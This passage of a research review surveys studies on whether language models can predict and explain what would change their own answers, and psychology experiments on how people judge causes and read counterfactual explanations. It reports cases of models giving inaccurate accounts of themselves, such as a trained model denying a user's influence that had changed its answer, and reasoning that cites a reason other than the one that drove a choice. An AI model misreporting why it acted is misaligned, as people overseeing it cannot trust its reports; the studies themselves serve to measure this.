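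When asked for the smallest edit, a model would fail about half the time if it aimed right at the boundary between the two answers and missed equally often on either side. So o3's 50% success rate on the income task is less bad than it sounds. But most of the other rates are far below half, so the models usually stopped too soon. Excess distance covers only the successful edits, many of which probably started close to the boundary, so it doesn't measure how far the failures fell short.

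### What a failed edit shows

A model may fail because it edits badly, misreads the task, or can't predict which changes would alter its own answer. These causes are hard to separate when the text is a film review, since a model could identify the word that mattered and still write a clumsy replacement. In these tasks, the model edits only by choosing new values from a list, so bad writing can't explain a failure.

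Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the models could use the distance measure by giving each one a house and asking which of four others was nearest. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were right at least 98% of the time, and the others 58% to 72% of the time. Trouble with the arithmetic may explain some failures, but not those of o3, which got every question right. The boundary also shifted little from one wording to the next. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3, 91% of the edits that had originally failed also failed under every new wording.

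At first, misreading the task seemed the more likely explanation. In 30 samples of its reasoning, a version of DeepSeek-R1 calculated distances correctly but treated the boundary as belonging to some other system, and never considered how it would itself answer the edited input. The researchers then gave it a six-step plan that told it to imagine seeing each candidate edit in a new conversation, predict its answer and adjust the edit. It followed the plan, but its success rate on house prices rose only from 21% to 23%, and its predictions of its own answers were often wrong.

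That leaves a lack of knowledge as the best explanation, at least for this model and task. This wouldn't be surprising, since, as Mayne and colleagues point out, the usual training methods never reward a model for predicting its own answers in a separate conversation. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Larger models and film reviews

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models had to label film reviews positive or negative and decide whether one statement follows from another. People had already marked the words in each text that they considered evidence for the right answer, so the researchers could measure what share of a model's changes to a text fell on marked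 words.

| Model | Film reviews: label changed | Statements: label changed | Film reviews: changes on marked words | Statements: changes on marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 3% | 22% | 33% | 24% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 44% | 21% | 40% | 35% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 80% | 65% | 36% | 42% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82% | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% | 29% | 32% |
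| Qwen, 3 billion | 22% | 55% | 35% | 42% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 65% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 81% | 84% | 40% | 47% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 92% | 95% | 43% | 46% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94% | 94% | 54% | 49% |

On average, the share of edits that changed the label rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance. The two results are compatible, because the smallest model Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, and most of the gains in the table come below 14 billion. The smallest models in the table may also have failed because they edit poorly or don't follow instructions well, in which case their failures would be little evidence about self-knowledge.

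Both studies conclude that large models can usually write an edit that changes their own label, but that the edit should be checked. The studies measured small edits differently, which may be why their results seem to disagree. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal changes, and their larger models still succeeded more than 80% of the time. They measured how much of the original text survived, while Mayne and colleagues measured how far an edit went beyond the smallest one that would have worked. An edit can preserve most of a review and still change five words where one would have been enough. The film review prompts also told the models to change the words "crucial for classification", which could lead them to replace every negative word.

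Kalyvas and colleagues also tried two variations on the basic prompt, which had an average success rate of 62% over the 20 combinations of model and task. When the original classification stayed in the conversation while the model wrote its edit, the average was 65%. When the model first had to list the words that had caused the label, its changes were usually smaller and fell more often on words that people had marked. The researchers say that this made the edits less faithful, but their figures are mixed. Listing the words first gave an average of 63% and did better than the basic prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations, but it lowered the rate for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. An edit that agrees with human readers therefore does not necessarily identify what mattered to the model.

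A model can write a successful edit without self-knowledge. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" would change the label that almost any competent classifier gives a film review, and a model can learn that from ordinary English. The basic prompt asked for an edit that would make "the classifier" predict the other label, without mentioning that the classifier was the model itself. It worked nearly as well as the version that kept the original answer in view. One could test for self-knowledge by running each edit on other models too, to see whether it works better on the model that wrote it. Kalyvas and colleagues ran each edit only on the model that wrote it.

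### Does the explanation mention the word that mattered?

When asked why it gave a label, a model usually gives a reason rather than an edit to the text that would change the label. In 2023 Pepa Atanasova and colleagues proposed testing such reasons by inserting a word into the text. If adding "stale" before "food" turns a positive label negative, but the model explains the negative label by citing slow service, the explanation has left out a word that changed the label.

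A model could pass this test every time by repeating the whole text as its explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, therefore measure the correlation between two yes-or-no facts: whether the inserted word changed the answer, and whether the explanation mentioned it. For example, suppose that 20 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the explanation mentions the inserted word in 12 of those 20 cases and in 16 of the other 80. The correlation is:

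(12 × 64 − 8 × 16) / √(20 × 80 × 28 × 72) ≈ 0.36

Repeating the whole text would no longer help, because the explanation would mention every inserted word whether or not it mattered.

The test covered 62 models from eight families, with 20,000 insertions for each of three tasks that require common sense. Larger models tended to score higher. Half the models had been trained to follow instructions, and the other half continued a text that contained explanations written by people. Neither half did consistently better. Much of the difference between the two halves came from the length of their explanations, since a longer explanation mentions more of the words that mattered and more that didn't.

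Siegel and colleagues are cautious about the trend with model size. If a problem has one natural solution, a competent model will probably use it, and an explanation that sounds right to people will also be true of the model. A model could therefore score highly by solving the problem well and imitating how people explain such solutions, without any self-knowledge.

They also acknowledge that inserting one word at a time misses redundant reasons, like the two words in review B. If someone inserted "rude" into review A, an explanation citing that word would count as a false alarm.

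### Can a reader predict the other answers?

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested models' explanations against something close to Woodward's "what-if" standard for good explanations. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answers to related questions. GPT-4, for instance, answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

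The main score is precision:

precision = correct predictions / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, explanations from GPT-3.5 had a precision of about 77%, and those from GPT-4 between 81% and 84%. On a second task, choosing which of two replies people would prefer, precision was about 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4, with GPT-4 used in place of human readers. Guessing would be right about half the time on either task. The researchers checked that the test can detect bad explanations by making the models defend the answer they had not chosen, and precision on the general knowledge questions fell from 83% to 38%.

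Some wrong predictions may come from the reader's own assumptions. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader will expect it to answer that pigs can, but the model may not classify pigs as omnivores. Chen and colleagues told readers to rely on their own general knowledge in such cases, because testing the model on each such fact would have been too slow.

People's ratings of whether an explanation was factually correct and coherent were almost uncorrelated with its precision (about 0.02), although the raters agreed with one another fairly well (about 0.38). This is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge self-explanations by reading them. Both models are now several generations old, but the finding is a reason to keep testing newer ones.

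### Finding the cause of odd behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, look for the causes of unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations. Their procedure, which they developed in a research programme at the AI company Anthropic, has four steps:

1. Run the model under study 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
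2. Have another model, Claude Opus 4.6, pick out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses.
3. Have the same model investigate by editing the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, running the first model 30 times on each version and measuring how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have it score how well the experiments support the resulting explanation, and discard the weaker cases.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain some code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from zero up to one less than "max" and then adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually said 2 to 9. The investigation found how often it made this mistake after various changes:

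| Change to the prompt | Wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" becomes "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" becomes "offset" | 7% |
| "max" and "min" become "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| The surrounding code is gone | 93% |
| A comment explains what the two values do | 73% |

Gemma makes the mistake because the pair of names suggests a lower and an upper limit, and it follows the names even though it works through the arithmetic correctly. Renaming "min" alone nearly removes the mistake, so anyone who saw only that edit might blame the word "min". The result for "upper" and "lower" suggests that the cause is the meaning of the names. A good answer to "why did it get this wrong?" therefore took several counterfactuals, including some about changes that made little difference. This fits the weak version of the claim, though the procedure can find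 only causes that show up when someone edits the prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments to test whether a model could predict their results. They turned the experiments into claims that a given edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by 15 or less. They left out edits with effects in between, vague causes, and edits that changed several things at once. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and judged the claim without running anything. For Gemma, it correctly judged 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones.

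Three tools that describe a model's internal representations in words didn't improve these predictions beyond what a careful reader could guess. Their descriptions often mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. One tool's descriptions included the connection for only 3 of 479 true claims. The researchers used the tools only to read the representations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment. Other tools might do better.

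### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models on claims about their own behaviour, Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. After each conversation, the model had to say whether a particular edit would have changed what it did.

They then tested the models on hints, which had not been part of the training, to see whether the skill carried over. In some conversations, the hint was the user's opinion about whether the writer of a post had behaved badly in a personal dispute. In others, it was a cue given with a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's supposed answer. The model had followed the hint in every case, and had to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The table shows how often it said yes.

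| Who predicts | Opinion had mattered | Opinion had not mattered | Cue had mattered | Cue had not mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
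| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the small model almost always answered yes and the large one almost always answered no, so their answers conveyed very little information. Both improved with training, but the large model still denied that the user's opinion had influenced it in 89% of the cases where that opinion had changed its answer. On claims from new investigations, both trained models distinguished true from false about as well as Opus 4.8 did.

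Training could have taught the models to use their own internal workings or taught them general facts about how they behave. To find out which, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, and then trained both on the same claims about Llama. A model with special access to its own workings should predict itself better than another model with the same training can, but neither model did. Belinda Li and colleagues did find such an advantage with the same pair of models, in a narrower test that used only hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear across such varied behaviour.

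Training the models to write explanations in their own words worked less well. Their explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because the counterfactuals in them were specific and confident but often false. Karvonen and colleagues note that Mayne and others (2026) reported that self-explanations did help with predictions about tabular data, where the possible reasons are fewer and clearer.

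Letting a model reason in writing before it answers doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and in its reasoning it wrote that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

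## Experiments with people who ask why

A counterfactual can be true of a classifier and still not help the person who asked about it. Whether it helps depends on how people think, which psychologists have studied in two ways. Some look at whether people imagine alternatives when they judge what caused something. Others give people counterfactual explanations and see what they conclude. The results needn't agree, because people might naturally think in counterfactuals and still misread the ones a program gives them.

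### Where people look when they judge a cause

In football, a defender who deflects a shot into her own net has scored an own goal only if the ball was not already going in. In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017) tested whether people also judge causes by considering what would have happened otherwise. They showed thirty people 18 clips in which billiard ball A hits ball B, which then goes through a gate or misses it. Each person watched every clip twice while a device tracked their eyes, then rated how far they agreed with a statement. Each group of ten rated a different kind of statement.

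| Group | What the statement said | Looks along B's path without A |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | B would have gone through without A | 22% |
| Causal | A caused B to go through, or prevented it | 23% |
| Outcome | B went through the middle, or missed completely | 6% |

The last column gives the share of pre-collision eye movements that ended near the path B would have taken if A had not been there. The causal group looked there as often as the counterfactual group, although the researchers had kept counterfactual wording out of the causal group's statements.

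In the clips where the counterfactual group was surest that B would otherwise have gone through, the causal group agreed most strongly that A had prevented it. Across the 18 clips, predictions based on the counterfactual group's ratings correlated at 0.92 with the causal group's ratings. It made no difference how narrowly B had actually missed or gone in.

Before the collision, however, B's path is not yet counterfactual, so people who look along it may simply be guessing where B is going. Gerstenberg and colleagues reply that people knew which question was coming and collected the information while they could. The researchers also found the same pattern in looks after the collision, but in many clips A then rolled along the path B would have taken, so it was hard to tell which ball people had in mind.

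Krasich, O'Neill and De Brigard (2022), in *Eye-tracking mental simulation during retrospective causal reasoning*, avoided this problem by removing the balls from the screen. Their 41 participants played a game in which attackers moved a ball left or right and defenders moved a goalkeeper. After watching the result, they looked at a blank screen while following a prompt to remember what happened, imagine having moved the other way, or think about how their move had caused the result. Attackers looked more often at where the objects would have gone after the other choice when thinking about causes than when simply remembering. Defenders showed no significant increase, which Krasich and colleagues attributed to too little data.

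The attackers' results are better evidence of counterfactual thinking, but that thinking may not have been spontaneous. The researchers encouraged all participants to form a mental picture, and the same participants kept switching between the three prompts, so they were probably already thinking about the other choice.

In both experiments, the researchers had already picked out the possible cause, so the results bear on Pearl's premise about how people judge a cause, but not on how people think of one.

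### Scenes with more balls

According to process theories, a cause passes something like force to its effect, and people judge causes by following what actually happened. Hall's idea that Suzy's throw produced the shattering is of this kind. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment*, Gerstenberg and others tried to combine this approach with the counterfactual one. Their model takes into account whether the outcome would have occurred without the candidate cause and whether the candidate affected how it occurred. When a scene contained several possible causes, the model matched people's judgements better than a rule based only on what actually happened.

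Lu, Bechlivanidis and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Causal judgments in complex situations*, tested the same model on scenes with up to 12 balls. Three groups of 50 people watched the same 20 clips, in all of which B went through the gate. They answered different questions:

- Would B have gone through if A had not been there?
- Did A influence how B went through, either by hitting it or through a chain of collisions?
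- Did A cause B to go through?

Answers to the question about influence predicted the causal judgements with a correlation of 0.935. The counterfactual answers alone had a correlation of 0.81, and adding them to the answers about influence raised the correlation only to 0.941. Influence alone best explained the judgements of 29 of the 50 people who judged causes. The counterfactual alone was best for 12, and a mixture of the two was best for the other nine.

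In the model, A influences B if nudging A slightly would have changed B's path at least slightly, so influence is a counterfactual too. But Lu and colleagues note that checking for influence amounts to tracking which balls touched, which is what their instructions told people to look for. People can track contact without imagining anything that didn't happen.

The counterfactual question was also harder in crowded scenes. People's average certainty about it fell from 90 out of 100 with two balls to 62 with twelve, while their certainty about influence fell only from 87 to 78. In the scenes with the most balls, people gave almost the same answers to both questions, although the correct answers differed. They seem to have decided whether B would have gone through without A by checking whether A had touched it, and so to have used what happened to guess at the counterfactual. A counterfactual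 theory of causal judgement describes the reverse. The exact number of balls at which people switch to this method is unclear because there were only four clips for each number.

This is some of the best evidence that people can judge causes without imagining an alternative. It would count against the weak version of the claim only if their judgements were correct. Counterfactual and process theorists disagree about whether a ball is a cause if it touches B on the way to the gate but doesn't affect whether B goes in.

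### What people treat as normal

Suppose two cars crash at a junction after one runs a red light. The crash would not have happened if either car had been absent, so both pass the but-for test, but people tend to name the car that ran the light as the cause. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* found the same tendency in four experiments where people picked the cause of an outcome that had not happened yet.

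Counterfactual theorists explain this by saying that people more readily imagine alternatives in which things go normally, such as the driver stopping at the red light. O'Neill, Henne and colleagues tested this explanation in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (2025), using a story about a bar. Mike knocks a bottle, Jack reaches out to catch it, and Peter gets in Jack's way, so the bottle falls and spills. Each of 626 people rated either Mike or Peter as a cause of the spill on a scale from 0 to 1.

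| Version of the story | Mike | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Jack can reach the bottle, and Peter bumps him by accident | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Jack is a skilled juggler, and Peter pushes him on purpose | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Jack is slow and far away, and Peter pushes him on purpose | 0.80 | 0.53 |

In all three versions, the bottle would not have spilled without Mike or without Peter, so a simple test of necessity would rate them equally. People's ratings of the two differ much less when Jack is a juggler than when he is slow. O'Neill and colleagues predicted this, because Peter's push matters only in the alternatives where Jack was going for the bottle, and people imagine more of those if catching it would be normal for him. A process theory does not easily explain this result, since Jack never touches the bottle and his skill has no effect on the forces that made it fall.

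A second experiment, with about 2,000 people and five new stories, found an overall shift in the same direction. The evidence was weaker, though, and the ratings depended heavily on the story. The researchers also fitted two mathematical models to the bar story. Each model had four adjustable numbers and only four average ratings to match, so a good fit is only weak evidence for either model.

The main rival explanation is that people exaggerate the causal role of anyone they want to blame. Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, support it with a story about a music festival. Lauren fires coloured powder over the crowd without knowing that it can burn. Mark's cigarette sets it alight, and the fire injures several people. In some versions, Mark also breaks a rule. The table shows how much each broken rule raised people's agreement that Mark caused the injuries,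 relative to the typical spread of ratings.

| Rule that Mark broke | Different people read each version | Same people compared both versions |
|---|---|---|
| No smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| No going topless | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Everyone must wear a green cap | 0.45 | −0.04 |

Mark was supposed to wear a cap for an attempt at a world record, but wearing one would not have prevented the fire. People who imagine him obeying that rule should therefore see that the fire would still have happened. Yet the 195 people in the first experiment, who each read only one version, blamed him more when he broke the rule and also rated him as more of a cause. In the second experiment, 287 people read a version with a broken rule next to one without. The effects of the cap and the clothing were then too small to distinguish from chance, which suggests that people don't think such rules should matter once they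 notice the difference.

A counterfactual theorist could reply that the missing cap draws attention to Mark, so people imagine the concert without him and his cigarette. That is possible, but the experiment does not test it. The bias explanation does not easily explain the bar story, because nobody deserves blame for being good or bad at catching bottles. Both explanations may be right about different cases, and under either one, the but-for test alone does not predict what people say.

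People don't always judge causes by the exact rule that decides an outcome, even when they know it. *Plural Causes*, a study of a game in which players draw balls from urns, found that people judged the causes of a loss as if losing required drawing a white ball from every urn, even though they knew that fewer white balls were enough. Counterfactuals worked out from the exact rule may therefore not match the causes people would name.

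### The questions people want answered

People who cared only about counterfactuals would probably ask mostly "what if?" questions about AI systems. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (Shen and Huang, 2021) compared 218 papers from 2015 to 2020, all on explaining language-processing systems, with a list of 43 questions that users might ask. Another team had compiled the list from existing explanation methods and interviews with designers at IBM.

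Shen and Huang estimated that about 75% of the research used a form of explanation that could address "why is this instance given this prediction?", while under 1% used one that could address "why is the instance predicted P instead of Q?" Highlighting parts of the text was by far the most common form, and only three papers offered counterfactual explanations. These figures predate much of the work on counterfactual edits.

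In their conclusion, Shen and Huang connect 16 of the 43 questions with counterfactuals. This count is generous, because earlier in the paper they describe the 16 as questions about what a system cannot do and why, and say only that many are counterfactual. One of the 16 is about the limitations and biases of the data, which doesn't involve changing an input.

Only six questions on the list are directly about changing an input, such as how it would have to change to get a different prediction. Three more are contrastive but don't mention a change: why the system did not give some other prediction, why it predicted P instead of Q, and why two inputs got different predictions. On the list, "why" and "why not" are in one category and "what if" is in another. Classifying them as different requests is mild evidence against the strong version of the claim, but it doesn't affect the weak version,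 since answering a question can require counterfactual information that the question doesn't ask for.

The list doesn't show how often people ask each question, because it includes each one once, whether it is rare or common. It also covers AI systems in general, and someone whose review a classifier has mislabelled may want to know other things.

### When people apply the answer to the world

People who hear a counterfactual think about both the imagined case and the actual one. *Imaginative Thought*, a review of research on how people imagine possibilities, gives the example of someone who hears that if a shop had had roses, it would have had lilies. The listener quickly thinks of the shop having both flowers, and also of it having neither, which is the actual case. A counterfactual about a classifier should likewise bring to mind both the changed text and the actual one. But people may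 also draw conclusions about things other than the classifier.

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested for one such mistake. They asked 93 people to advise a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had used nine facts about Tom to predict that he earned less than £30,000. A third group also got a counterfactual for each fact, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

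Everyone then answered two main questions about each fact. The first was whether they would expect people with, say, an office plant to earn more. The second, which measures belief about causes, was whether they would recommend that Tom get one in the hope of raising his salary. Most people would expect somebody who rents a penthouse to be well paid, but few would advise Tom to rent one to get a raise.

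The counterfactuals made people more willing to recommend such changes than the prediction alone did. The counterfactuals did not significantly change how well people thought the facts predicted salaries, so greater trust in the system's predictions doesn't seem to explain the effect. The three groups' recommendations did not differ significantly for having an advanced degree or working in a particular sector, probably because people already believed that these affect pay.

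The effect was small, and Tešić and Hahn say that their first experiment had too few people to measure it reliably. They repeated the experiment with 271 people, half of whom read a warning that AI systems learn correlations and that a factor correlated with salary may not cause it. The counterfactuals had the same effect as before on people who did not read the warning. Among people who read it, those who got counterfactuals were no more willing to recommend the changes than those who got only the prediction.

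The counterfactuals were true of the imaginary system, but it was a mistake to treat them as true of the job market. People could easily make the same mistake with text classifiers. Suppose an applicant is told that a classifier would have graded her personal statement higher if she had mentioned a certificate. She might conclude that getting the certificate would make her better at the job, but the classifier may only have learned that strong applicants tend to have one.

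Tešić and Hahn attribute the effect to the counterfactuals alone, but they compared counterfactual explanations only with no explanation. A causal explanation, such as "The system predicted a low salary because Tom has no office plant", might mislead people just as much. To find out whether the counterfactual wording is responsible, researchers would have to give another group the causal explanation. The success of the warning is also hard to interpret, because the warning came close to telling people which answer the researchers thought was right, and some people may have changed their answers but not their beliefs.

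### Liking an explanation and understanding it

The salary experiments measured what people believed about pay, and did not test whether the counterfactuals helped them understand the AI system. Researchers could test this by asking people to predict the system's output for new inputs, as Chen and colleagues did with language models' explanations of themselves. Asking people whether they are satisfied with an explanation is easier, but it measures satisfaction rather than understanding.

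For example, people may be satisfied with "because it contains 'bland'" as an explanation of review B, even though it would mislead them about how the classifier would label the review without that word. Tešić and Hahn warn that more complex counterfactuals may take people longer to process and leave them less satisfied, so people may prefer an explanation that teaches them less.

Explanations can make people's understanding worse. Shen and Huang report that in their earlier work, highlighting the parts of a picture that had influenced an image classifier made people less able to make sense of its mistakes. They cite another study in which visual explanations may have had no effect on people's accuracy or their trust in the system. Those studies concerned highlighted pictures, and edited texts may work better or worse.

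The billiard experiments are an uncertain guide here too. People can picture where a ball would have gone because they have watched objects move all their lives, but they still struggled to do this with a dozen balls. Nobody has comparable experience of a neural network with millions of adjustable settings. Someone who wonders whether a classifier would have labeled a review positive without the word "bland" can easily imagine the edited review, but to learn its label they have to run the classifier or rely on somebody who has.
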